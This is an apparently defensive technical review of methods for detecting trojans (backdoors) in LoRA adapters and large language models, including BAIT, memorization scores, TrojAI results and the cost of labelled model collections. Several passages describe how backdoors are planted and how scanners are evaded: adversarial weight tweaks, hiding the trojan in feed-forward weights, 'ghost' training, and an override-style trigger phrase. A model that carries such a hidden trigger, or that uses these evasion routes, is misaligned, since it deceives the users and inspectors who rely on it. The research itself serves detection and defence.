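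Poisoning raised the average by 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only 0.26 times on the 7B model. The shift itself was much smaller on the 7B model, and the variation among clean adapters was roughly twice as large. Training more clean adapters would give a more accurate estimate of this variation but would not reduce it.

Lelle attributes the variation to the adapter's random starting weights. This is plausible, because LoRA normally starts with A random and B at zero, so A determines which input patterns can influence the first updates to B. But the same seed also set the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. The choice of examples cannot be the whole explanation, since the clean adapters also differed by seed. The effects of the starting weights and the data order cannot be separated in these experiments.

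A better test would train a clean and a trojaned adapter from each of many random initializations and vary the data order separately. Comparing these pairs would show which statistics change because of the trojan and which vary by chance. An inspector could not use such pairs directly, because the supplier's seed is usually unknown.

### Why the results differ

PEFTGuard was 100% accurate on several sets of Llama 2 7B adapters, while Lelle's statistics barely beat chance on Qwen 2.5 7B. These results are compatible because PEFTGuard learns a pattern across a billion numbers from up to 400 labelled adapters, whereas each of Lelle's statistics reduces the adapter to one number. A trojan can change the pattern of an update without making the update noticeably larger. Sun and colleagues found support for this in one of their own tests, where accuracy on the news adapters fell from 98% to 50%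 when they replaced the convolutional layer with one that only averages neighbouring entries.

The adapters also differed. Most PADBench adapters have rank 256, and 5% of their training examples were poisoned. Lelle's have rank 16, and some of the 7B ones were trained on only three poisoned examples among about 550 and had an average ASR of 6%. Including these weak trojans makes the test harder, but the statistics also failed to separate many adapters with effective trojans from clean ones.

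In every study, detectors scored best on test adapters made the same way as the labelled ones. This is a reasonable test if the inspector can reproduce the supplier's training method, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work on an adapter from an unknown supplier, who may have used a different task, trigger, rank or training program.

Lelle's results on the 1.5B model raise a further doubt about what a scanner detects. Three adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had an ASR of at most 2%, so their trojans did not work, yet the statistic was higher for all three than for any clean adapter. It was also higher for the adapter with 5 poisoned examples (1.101 × 10⁻⁴) than the average for adapters with 20 (1.085 × 10⁻⁴), whose trojans usually worked. The statistic seems to respond to a few examples that contradict the rest of the training data, whether or not they produce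 a trojan. If so, ordinary labelling errors might cause false alarms. Clean adapters trained on correctly labelled triggers, like some of TrojAI's clean models, would be a good control.

### Running the adapter

Lelle compared the weight statistics with a behavioural test. The test puts each of about 20 phrases in front of prompts that the adapter should label INJECTION and measures how often the answer changes to BENIGN. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average rate across all phrases. If one phrase changes 50% of the answers and 20 others change 1% each, the average is 3.3% and the score is 0.47.

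The threshold of 0.025, set on the 1.5B model, transferred without adjustment to the 7B model and Llama 3.2 1B. With the exact trigger removed from the list, the test flagged all six trojaned adapters for the 7B model and all three for Llama 3.2 1B. It did not flag the one clean adapter tested for each model.

The list still contained phrases similar to the trigger, such as references to other RFC documents. The Qwen adapters had learned to respond to almost any mention of an RFC. The Llama adapters had learned to respond to "per" at the start of the prompt, so even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" changed 85–90% of the answers in the two Llama adapters with the strongest trojans. When the list had no RFC phrases, the test missed 5 of the 30 trojaned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The weight statistic detected all five, so the two tests were worth combining on that model.

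The behavioural test failed on a different trigger. Lelle trained three more adapters to respond to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the test's list of phrases contained nothing similar, they scored between 0.019 and 0.031, while a clean adapter scored 0.029 and would have been flagged at the threshold of 0.025. The test transfers well between models, but only if one of its phrases resembles the trigger. It also requires the inspector to know which wrong answer to look for, which is easy for a filter with two labels and much harder for an adapter that writes text.

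An inspector who decides to use a suspicious adapter anyway can monitor it with *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The method runs the adapter on ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of the adapter's updates whose activations vary least. It then monitors the output of A there and rejects any prompt that produces a large spike at only a few tokens. In tests on 75 adapters, this blocked 98.5% of triggered prompts. Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, it protects a model in use but does not determine beforehand whether the adapter has a trojan. The adapter should also stay separate from the base model, because Obidov and Guo found that merging the two weakens the signal for other monitors.

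### Ways to evade a scanner

PADBench is public, so an attacker can use it to train a copy of PEFTGuard. Sun and colleagues tested this by adjusting the weights of trojaned adapters until the copy classified them as clean. Random noise never fooled the original PEFTGuard, but these adjustments often did. One method got 65% of the adapters past it with an average ASR of 79%, and another got 87% past it with an average ASR of 57%. Clean accuracy stayed at 97% in both cases.

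Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker must give up a lot to evade detection. For these two methods, though, the tradeoff seems acceptable to an attacker, since a trojan that works more than half the time is still dangerous and users would notice no loss of quality. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test evasion, but they suggest that an attacker could spread the update over more directions or more attention matrices.

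An attacker might find it simpler to put the trojan in weights the scanner doesn't read. PEFTGuard normally reads only Q and V, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues read only the attention matrices. In Lelle's adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, poisoning increased the feed-forward updates by 1.9–2.9% and the attention updates by only 0.4–1.4%.

Lelle also replaced some of a trojaned adapter's activations with those of a clean adapter while the model ran. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18–21 cut the ASR from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the V projection never lowered it below 47%, regardless of the layers chosen. This experiment used only one pair of adapters, but it suggests that the feed-forward updates can produce most of a trojan's effect. If an attacker trained only the feed-forward matrices, a scanner limited to attention weights would have no updates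 to inspect.

Some adapter files also contain complete replacements for the embedding matrix or output head, usually because the fine-tuner added tokens. The singular values of BA don't measure changes to these matrices, but the inspector can compare them row by row with the base model's matrices. The inspector should therefore list every matrix in the file before computing any features.

### Other kinds of add-on module

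Other small modules do not have an update BA, so the scanners above do not work on them directly. A bottleneck adapter, for example, adds to each layer a small network of two thin matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The inspector can decompose each matrix, but because of the nonlinear function, the product of the two does not describe the module's full effect.

Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds learned key and value vectors that every position can attend to. The inspector could compare these vectors with those from clean modules for the same base model. IA3 multiplies the model's keys, values and feed-forward activations by learned numbers. A multiplier of 1 has no effect, so each multiplier's distance from 1 is a natural feature for a detector to use. These suggestions follow from how the modules work, and no published study appears to have tested whether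 they detect trojans.

The closest evidence comes from *Obliviate* (2024), whose experiments include bottleneck adapters and prefix tuning but assume that the trojan is in the base model. The user trains a trusted module that suppresses the trojan's effect. This can help someone with a suspect encoder, but it does not help an inspector decide whether a downloaded module is safe.

### Adapters from public hubs

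Sun and colleagues, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and Lelle all tested their detectors on adapters from controlled collections, and none reports scanning adapters uploaded by strangers. Their clean adapters are much more uniform than those on a hub. Lelle's all perform one task. Those used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues come from eight datasets and share one rank and one layer. On a hub, adapters for the same base model may differ in rank, scale, training length and the matrices they change, and some are combinations of other adapters.

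Before trusting a score, an inspector should run the scanner on other adapters that have the same base model, rank and set of modified matrices and come from several publishers. Some of these adapters may contain trojans, but probably few do. If the scanner flags a large share of them, it is probably responding to ordinary differences in training, and the inspector will need a more varied set of labelled adapters.

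## What happened when detectors were tried on billion-parameter generative models

TrojAI held two detection rounds on large generative models in 2024, with very different results. In the first, llm-pretrain-apr2024, four teams ranked every trojaned model above every clean one. In the second, llm-instruct-oct2024, the submitted detectors stayed below a ROC-AUC of 0.6, not far from guessing. The dataset names are safer labels than round numbers because Reese and colleagues number the first round 19 in some chapters and 20 in another.

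### The models in each round

NIST made the llm-pretrain-apr2024 models by training Llama 2, Meta's open language model, further on next-token prediction, using full fine-tuning and LoRA. According to the winning team, NIST started from the 7-billion-parameter chat version. NIST trained 209 candidates, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the share of poisoned examples (1% or 2%). A trojaned model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and it scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 0.25.

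The triggers and planted outputs were fixed phrases, and a model could have several triggers. NIST trained some models to produce the output immediately after the trigger and others to produce it at any later point.

For llm-instruct-oct2024, NIST used instruction-tuned models, which learn from pairs of requests and answers. Reese and colleagues report that the trigger was still an exact word or phrase, but it now altered the meaning of the answer. An open Llama model wrote a second, altered answer to each request in a public instruction dataset, and the trojaned models learned to give that kind of answer when the trigger was present. One of them, for example, answers correctly and then advertises an invented product.

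| | llm-pretrain-apr2024 | llm-instruct-oct2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training / test models | 12 / 12 | 11 / 136 |
| Training task | Predict the next token of a text | Answer a request |
| Trigger | Fixed phrase | Fixed word or phrase |
| Planted behaviour | Fixed phrase | Change in the answer's meaning |
| Average file size per model | 12.7 GB | 2.2 GB |
| ROC-AUC | 1.00 for four teams | Below 0.6 |

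The file sizes are calculated from the totals that Reese and colleagues list. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 13 GB at 16 bits per weight, so NIST probably stored many of the llm-instruct-oct2024 models as adapters or built them on smaller bases. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, so an increase in model size cannot explain the gap between the two rounds.

The detectors' cross-entropy in llm-instruct-oct2024 was above 1.0, much worse than the 0.69 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time, so they were often confident and wrong.

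### Which winning entries ran the model

At least two of the four perfect entries in llm-pretrain-apr2024 ran the suspect model: BAIT, from the team led by Purdue University (cross-entropy 0.32), and SRI's memorization score (0.28). Reese and colleagues don't list the other two among their trigger-inversion or weight-analysis results, so it is unclear how those entries worked. Reese and colleagues report no success by weight analysis in either round.

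The detailed results for BAIT cover two revisions of llm-pretrain-apr2024, and it scored 1.00 on both. They do not show that it also succeeded on llm-instruct-oct2024, although the Purdue team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds". The team had developed BAIT for the first revision and submitted it to the second without any tuning, weeks before any other team submitted an entry. The second perfect score strengthens the evidence, but 12 test models are too few to show how often a detector would err.

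### BAIT: searching for the planted output

Trigger inversion is harder on a generative model than on a classifier because the attacker's desired output could be any text, rather than one of a short list of labels. The search therefore has two unknowns, the trigger and the output. BAIT searches only for the output, an approach called target inversion.

It relies on how generative models learn. Each poisoned example trains the model to predict every token of the planted output from all the text before it, including the output's earlier tokens. After enough examples, the beginning of the output becomes a strong cue for the rest, even without the trigger. The Purdue team proved, under specific assumptions about the training, that when the first planted token is appended to enough ordinary prompts, the average probability of each planted token that follows stays above a high lower bound.

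Suppose an attacker has planted the output "Click this link for more information". BAIT would find it as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary prompts, such as "How do I boil an egg?"
2. Append the same candidate token, here "Click", to every prompt, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
3. Run the model and average the probabilities of the next token over all the prompts.
4. Append the token with the highest average and repeat, building up a sequence.
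5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary. Flag the model if the average probability stays high throughout any of the sequences.

In a clean model, the token that follows "Click" depends on the prompt, so the probability averaged over prompts is spread across many tokens. In the trojaned model, "this" is the most likely next token whatever the prompt is about.

Averages over a limited number of prompts are noisy, so the correct token may rank second or third. BAIT therefore keeps several of the best tokens at each step and continues the search from each. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, to drop sequences whose continuation is too uncertain. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and BAIT flagged models that scored above 0.9.

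The search takes a lot of computation. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so with 20 prompts the first step alone takes 640,000 predictions. But BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so an inspector can also use it on a model available only through an online service.

The team tested BAIT on 125 models, about half of them trojaned:

- 12 came from llm-pretrain-apr2024.
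- The team fine-tuned 110 itself, from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The trojans required two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. Either phrase alone had no effect.
- Three were closed OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. It used 200 examples for each and poisoned 10% of them. One planted output was a command that deletes files.

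BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods that the team adapted for comparison. One was DBS, the team's earlier method, which had worked well on text classifiers. On the generative models, these methods had to find a 10-token trigger and a 20-token output together. The triggers they found almost never made the model write the exact paired output, so the team gave the methods partial credit for overlapping words.

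The team fine-tuned 110 of the models itself and trojaned 55 of them, using planted outputs from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. Entrants in the competition knew the planted outputs and had to recover the triggers that produced them, so the competition's results do not show whether anyone could tell a trojaned model from a clean one.

BAIT gives the inspector text to read, while a weight classifier gives only a probability. The text is useful because harmless training can produce the same pattern as a trojan. For example, if a company fine-tuned a support assistant to end every answer with the same legal notice, BAIT would probably find the notice, and the inspector could recognise it at once and clear the model. A planted sentence that looked like a legal notice would be harder to judge.

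### The memorization score

SRI's method looks for any text that the model has learned by heart. It splits a sequence of tokens into a beginning x and an ending y, and computes

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))].

P(x, y) is the probability that the model writes x followed by y. The fraction in the brackets is how many times more likely y becomes when it follows x. Computing P(y) exactly would require averaging over every possible x, so SRI estimates it from a random sample.

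Reese and colleagues give "mercury laboratory thermometer" as an example of a trigger from this round. A trojaned model would complete the phrase from "mercury" alone, because the three words appeared together so often in its fine-tuning data. In an example with invented numbers, "mercury" and "laboratory thermometer" each have a probability of one in a million. In a clean model, the probability that "laboratory thermometer" follows "mercury" is 0.0001, which gives a score of 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a trojaned model, that probability is 0.9 and the score is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 27,000 times higher.

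The inspector does not know which sequences to score, so the method generates candidates, tries different splits for each, and keeps the split with the highest score. It flags the model if any score is suspiciously high. SRI also used the score to pick out training text from a language model's output, and it did slightly better than existing methods.

Clean models also memorize famous speeches and software licences. An inspector who has the base model could score the same sequences on it and ignore those that score equally high in both models. The remaining sequences would be text learned during fine-tuning, which might still be harmless.

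### Why the second round was so much harder

Both methods depend on repeated text, and llm-instruct-oct2024 had much less of it. An advertisement for an invented product changes with the user's question, so BAIT has no single sequence to reconstruct. Appending the first word of one advertisement to a prompt about something else would not make the model produce the rest.

The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so the memorization score might have caught it, but a one-word trigger has no ending for the model to complete. Developers also often train instruction-following models only on the answers, not the requests. If NIST did this, the model learned to react to the trigger without learning to write it, so the trigger would not show up in its generated text. The models in llm-pretrain-apr2024 were trained to continue a text, so they could learn the trigger and the output as one passage.

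Some of the poor scores may also reflect a lack of effort. NIST released the dataset in the program's last months, along with a separate round on removing trojans from language models, and several teams were submitting entries to that round between October and December 2024.

Reese and colleagues did not analyse the round, because they considered the scores too low for reliable conclusions. The planted behaviour, the training task and probably the base models changed at once, so comparing the two rounds cannot separate their effects. The most convincing explanation is that BAIT searches for a fixed output and these trojans have none. NIST has put the test models online, so someone could now test this directly, perhaps starting by running BAIT on the trojans whose answers vary least and most.

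### Weaker trojans in generative models

Since llm-pretrain-apr2024 included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, the perfect scores on it apply only to strong trojans. The Carnegie Mellon team that had tested detectors on weak trojans in question-answering models repeated the test on large language models. It looked through 40 of NIST's models and kept 12 that still did well on MMLU but in which no trigger reached a 95% success rate. It then ran only each team's best entry as of July 2024, because running every entry, as it had for the question-answering models, would have taken too long.

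The four detectors that had earlier achieved perfect scores now produced widely varying results, and Reese and colleagues report that performance fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. By comparison, the median detector had lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC in the question-answering round.

One possible reason for the difference is that many of the question-answering detectors read weights and seemed to respond to the effects of poisoned training, whether or not the trojan worked, while BAIT and the memorization score respond to text that the model has learned thoroughly. A trojan can be weak because the model learned the planted output poorly, in which case both methods should perform poorly. It can also be weak because the model learned the output well but linked it only loosely to the trigger, in which case BAIT should still find it. This could explain why some detectors performed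 better than others, though Reese and colleagues do not separate the two cases.

Twelve models are too few for precise conclusions, and "weak" here could mean an attack success rate of 94% or of nearly zero. The result should still worry an inspector, because someone might be able to get a trojan past these detectors just by training it less thoroughly.

### A later scanner that also relies on memorization

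Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), starts from the same observation as SRI's method, that trojaned models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples and may leak pieces of them when generating text freely. The scanner collects these pieces as candidate triggers, runs the model on them, and checks for the changes in output probabilities and attention patterns that triggers typically cause. It needs no labelled example models and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

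The scanner works best on trojans with fixed outputs, but the attention patterns may also help with open-ended ones. Reese and colleagues examined two trojaned versions of Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. One version answers in a condescending tone when the prompt contains "thick", and the other does so when it contains "seriously". In each version, the trigger word received more attention than the same word did in a clean model or in the version with the other trigger. The comparison used only five prompts per trigger, and the researchers already knew which words to look at.

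A scanner of this kind can check a trigger only if the model leaks it and the scanner finds it among the candidates. In September 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues reported a test in which only one of 512 free generations related to the trojan. At that rate, an inspector would need about 1,500 generations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related to the trojan, and would have to notice it without knowing what the trojan was about. The ΔW method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it reads the planted behaviour from the weights.

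### Why weight evidence fades as models grow

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and that the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant in large, complex ones. They attribute this partly to spare capacity, because a trojan can spread over weights that matter little to the main task.

NIST researchers explored this idea with tiny networks, each with six layers of eight units, that sort coloured dots into two classes. They recorded which units were active for each dot and measured how much of each layer's capacity each class used. Trojaned networks differed from clean ones, and the difference grew with the trojan's share of the network. A trojan 2.25 times as large made the difference 2.24 times as large for one class and 2.37 times as large for the other. Even in these tiny networks, the smallest differences were about the same size as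 the typical variation from retraining the same network.

It is less clear that spare capacity explains the difficulty with generative models. The argument depends on the capacity left over after the main task, and predicting text of every kind is much harder than labelling film reviews, so a model with 7 billion parameters may have less spare capacity than a sentiment classifier with 100 million.

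The shortage of examples is a simpler problem. Suppose six of the 12 training models in llm-pretrain-apr2024 were trojaned. There are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12, so a weight unrelated to the trojan has a 2 in 924 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If the weights varied independently, about 15 million of the 7 billion would separate them by chance. One of the question-answering architectures had 40 training models and 82 million weights, and the same calculation gives an expected number of about 0.001. NIST had deliberately cut the number of training models in later rounds to encourage detectors that need few examples. That decision alone would have ruled out the linear classifier that did so well on question answering.

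A trojan may also require only a small change to a large model. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, an attack by Li and colleagues that directly edits the weights of a chosen feed-forward layer instead of using ordinary training. With only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, it planted trojans in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The attack success rate was often close to 100%, and the models' normal performance hardly changed. Grimes and colleagues extended this kind of editing to triggers that are topics, such as computer science. Such an edit would barely change the mean or histogram of all the model's weights.

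A small change that is hard to see in the full weights is easier to see in ΔW, the difference between a model's weights and those of the base model it was fine-tuned from. NIST fine-tuned all its large language models from existing ones, so an inspector who has the right base model can compute ΔW. If an attacker edited only one layer of a public model, ΔW would be zero everywhere except in that layer. The edit would be harder to find if the attacker then fine-tuned the whole model on legitimate data. Even so, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions linked to trojans in the ΔW of 7-billion-parameter models, so trojans can still leave evidence in models of that size.

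A trojan in a model of this size can be obvious in the model's activations once it is triggered. The Carnegie Mellon team took 40 models that NIST had trained for llm-pretrain-apr2024 and fitted a simple linear test to their activations to distinguish inputs that set off a trojan from inputs that did not. For each trojan, the team recorded the highest ROC-AUC at any layer, and the median was 0.993. For nearly all the trojans, the signal reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers. The average was 0.998 when the planted output came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Poisoning 2% of the data instead of 1% made almost no difference. The test requires the triggers, so it can't be used to inspect a model whose triggers are unknown.

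The program's direct evidence on model size comes from the ICSI team, which found that accuracy fell as models grew. The team's warning about confounders applies even more strongly to generative models, because the number of training examples, the task and the type of trojan all changed along with size between the text-classifier rounds and the language-model rounds.

PEFTGuard succeeded on adapters for one 7-billion-parameter model, while Lelle's statistics, used singly, barely beat chance on adapters for another. Parameter count can't explain this difference either. The methods and the adapters differed, and PEFTGuard had far more labelled examples to learn from.

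## Whether enough labelled example models can be built

Each of TrojAI's two detection rounds on generative models gave teams at most a dozen labelled examples, too few to train a classifier on model weights. The computation needed to make more depends on what kind of model the examples have to resemble. Pretraining a separate 7-billion-parameter model takes about 300,000 times as much computation as training an adapter for an existing one.

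### The cost of a thousand models

Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Suppose one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre card. Fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens then takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,050 seconds,

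or about 0.3 GPU-hours. Ten million tokens is a realistic amount. The models in NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, a TrojAI round on removing trojans, learned from 20,000 prompts each, which comes to 10 million tokens if a prompt and its answer average 500.

LoRA training doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces the factor of 6 to about 4. The adapters in the table have rank 16 and modify the four attention matrices in each of 32 layers. The pretraining row assumes 2 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

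| Population | GPU-hours per model | GPU-hours for 1,000 | Storage for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters for one 7B base | 0.2 | 190 | 34 GB |
| Full fine-tunes of one 7B base | 0.3 | 290 | 14 TB |
| Full fine-tunes of one trillion-parameter base | 42 | 42,000 | 2,000 TB |
| Separately pretrained 7B models | 58,000 | 58 million | 14 TB |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the thousand full fine-tunes of a 7B base model would cost about $600. The thousand pretrained models would cost about $117 million and take eight months to train on 10,000 GPUs. TrojAI preferred to train models from scratch because separate random initializations give more varied weights, but Reese and colleagues report that NIST fine-tuned all its large language models to save computation.

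The main advantage of adapters is lower memory use, not speed. Full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7B model, which is more than an 80 GB card can hold. With LoRA, the frozen base takes 14 GB and the adapter adds little.

Storage becomes a serious problem for the largest models. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in October 2026. One copy takes about 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. Reading a thousand copies of that size at 1 GB per second would take 23 days, and the inspector would have to read them all again for every new feature tested. The table's estimate of 42 GPU-hours is probably too high, since many models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token, but the inspector still has to store all of them.

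### How many examples a classifier needs

Larger models need few extra examples to keep weights from separating clean and trojaned models perfectly by chance. In a 7B model, 15 million weights are expected to do so with six examples of each kind, but only 0.4 with 19 of each. For a model with a trillion weights, 23 of each bring the expected number down to 0.2.

Imperfect separation would still often occur by chance, so these numbers are minimums. PEFTGuard, the adapter scanner, is a better guide. After training on 100 labelled adapters, it was 97% accurate on adapters for a 7B model.

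Variety raises the number of models needed much more than size does. Covering four tasks, five kinds of trigger, four planted behaviours and three training recipes would require 240 combinations. With ten trojaned and ten clean models for each combination, the population would contain 4,800 models. Fully fine-tuning them from a 7B base would take 1,400 GPU-hours and 67 TB of storage, which a university could afford. An attacker could still choose a combination that isn't among the 240.

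The example models also need to vary in how they were trained. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors tolerated changes in architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of passes over the data, model accuracy, trigger characteristics and noise. A thousand models that differ only in their random seed would therefore be much less useful than a thousand trained in different ways.

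### Checking that the labels are true

Every trojaned model must be tested to confirm that its trojan works and that the model is still useful. For llm-pretrain-apr2024, NIST required a score above 0.38 on MMLU and an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger. This testing takes time. If MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions average 700 tokens each with worked examples, the model processes about as many tokens as it did in fine-tuning, with a third of the compute per token.

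Many candidate models fail or are surplus. NIST trained 209 for this round, and Reese and colleagues list 24 in the finished dataset, about one in nine. Across the whole program, they count 28,235 unreleased models from ten rounds and 19,264 released ones. The first sentiment round accounts for 15,464 of the unreleased models. These figures overstate the failure rate, because NIST describes some of the unreleased models as extras, while others missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success. If only one candidate in nine were usable, a thousand full fine-tunes of a 7B base would take about 2,500 GPU-hours instead of 290, which is still feasible.

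Discarding weak trojans also makes the population less realistic. In the mitigation round, NIST aimed for trojan success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, give or take 10%. A builder could keep the models with weak trojans and record their success rates. Models whose trojans failed completely are also useful for testing whether a detector responds to a working trojan or only to poisoned training data.

It is harder to verify that a model is clean than that it is trojaned. Builders can be sure they didn't add a trojan, but not that the public base model had none. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", vulnerabilities that clean models develop by learning false shortcuts from their data. These caused false alarms throughout the program. A trojan in the shared base matters less when classifying fine-tunes, because every example has it and it can't help separate the two groups. However,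 a "clean" verdict then covers only what fine-tuning added.

The clean and trojaned models also have to match in everything except the trojan. If the builder trained clean models for two passes over the data and trojaned ones for four, a classifier could separate them by the size of the weight changes alone and still score perfectly on held-out models. Some clean models must be trained on the trigger words paired with normal answers, as some of TrojAI's were.

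### Collections that already exist

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released the largest public collection of fully generative models for this purpose, with about 800 trojaned models built on six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The collection covers four planted behaviours and five kinds of trigger, including a single token ("pls"), a phrase, a writing style and the mention of a person. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, usually 10%.

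| Collection | Models | Parameters | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PADBench | 13,300 adapters | Up to 13 billion | Several tasks and triggers; half clean in most settings |
| ToxScreen | About 800 trojaned, plus clean controls | 1 to 70 billion | Four behaviours, five kinds of trigger, three poisoning rates |
| TrojAI's three language-model rounds | 194 | Up to 9 billion | Fixed phrases and changes of meaning |
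| Rando and colleagues' competition | 5, all trojaned | 7 billion | One behaviour, five triggers |

TrojAI's 194 language models are 1% of the models it released but take up 25% of the storage. The competition models were easier than most to inspect because 25% of their training data was poisoned to ensure strong trojans (organisers' *Competition Report*, 2024).

According to Hughes and colleagues, the BackdoorLLM benchmark (2025) covers eight attack methods and three model families but does not vary the poisoning rate. PoisonBench (2025) varies the rate but has only one kind of trigger, and ELBA-Bench (2025) has five kinds of trigger and two behaviours. AuditBench (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. Such models can test whether an inspector finds planted behaviours, but a hidden behaviour without a trigger is not a trojan in the sense used here.

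Planting a trojan was less reliable than the literature on attacks suggests. The table below gives the attack success rate (in per cent) of the strongest trojan Hughes and colleagues obtained for each behaviour and base, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Base | Obeys harmful requests | Labels harmful prompts safe | Answers in a negative tone | Criticises one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
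| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 / 11 | 100 / 13 | 83 / 2 | 95 / 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 85 / 1 | 63 / 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 5 / 2 | 92 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 / 23 | 15 / 1 | 71 / 1 | 97 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79 / 45 | 70 / 0 | 75 / 3 | 55 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 / 0 | 96 / 8 | 8 / 1 | 100 / 0 |

Only six of these 24 trojans would have passed NIST's 95% rule, and six worked less than half the time. Model size does not explain the differences. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the trojan for false safety labels worked poorly, but the one for obeying harmful requests worked better than on any other model. The success rate also depends on who or what does the scoring. In another test in the same study, a trojan that made Llama 3.1 8B obey harmful requests scored 97%, compared with 82% in the table. A builder who uses one recipe on several base models will therefore get many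 models that are only doubtfully trojaned.

Hughes and colleagues used the collection to test whether a defender who knows the behaviour of concern, but has no training data or clean reference model, can find the trigger. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidate triggers by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches never found the real trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a trojan.

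Jailbreaks also confused the ranking. In the Qwen3 4B model with the false safety labels, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so first place meant nothing. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's parameters and its input jointly affect the behaviour:

ρ = σ₁(prompt with candidate) / σ₁(prompt without it),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the behaviour's mixed second derivative with respect to parameters and input. A trigger bypasses the model's normal refusal mechanism, which lowers ρ. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The calculation needs gradients from the running model, so it is not weight analysis, but it could help confirm a suspicion raised by the weights.

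Planting a trojan changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points compared with a matched clean fine-tune. Trojans that disabled refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the tone raised it. An inspector without a matched clean model would have trouble using these changes to detect a trojan, because ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model may differ by as much.

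The obvious next experiment is to train a weight classifier on Hughes and colleagues' models, which they did not do. If the models are spread evenly across the bases, each base has about 130 trojaned models, more than PEFTGuard needed. But the clean controls never saw the poisoned examples, so for triggers such as "pls", a classifier might detect exposure to the word rather than the trojan. Adding controls trained on "pls" with normal answers would fix this with little extra work.

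Labels for triggers can also be wrong. One group of models learned to respond to expressions for Joe Biden. In Llama 3.1 8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the same behaviour up to 97% of the time, though neither was in the poisoned data. Holding out "Barack Obama" as an unseen trigger would therefore test a detector on the same trojan it was trained on.

A population also needs trojans built to evade detection. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost" versions, with a penalty for activations and outputs that differed from the base model's on ordinary text. The penalty ruined every Llama 3.1 8B model. Excluding those, the versions with a planted negative tone still worked about 68% of the time. The penalty largely prevented the trojans that disable refusals, lowering their average success rate from 39% to 9%. Ghost training takes roughly twice the computation, so including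 such models is practical, but many attempts will fail.

### Where a population is practical

Enough labelled adapters can be built, since PADBench already has thousands. For full fine-tunes of base models up to about 10 billion parameters, the obstacle is the work of designing and checking the models rather than the price of computation. Hughes and colleagues built their collection as part of a research fellowship, using a university cluster and rented GPUs. At 70 billion parameters, they had to switch to LoRA because full fine-tuning needed too much memory.

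A thousand full fine-tunes of a trillion-parameter model would be a project for a large company or a government. They would take about 360,000 GPU-hours, allowing for eight rejected candidates per usable model, and cost $730,000 at $2 per hour. The model's developer could reasonably pay that, since it is small compared with the cost of pretraining, but a buyer who receives one suspect model could not.

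The population would also have to be rebuilt for each new base model, because nobody has shown that a weight classifier trained on models from one base works on models from another. To avoid duplicating this work, one organisation could build a population for each widely used base and publish it, as NIST did for the smaller text models.

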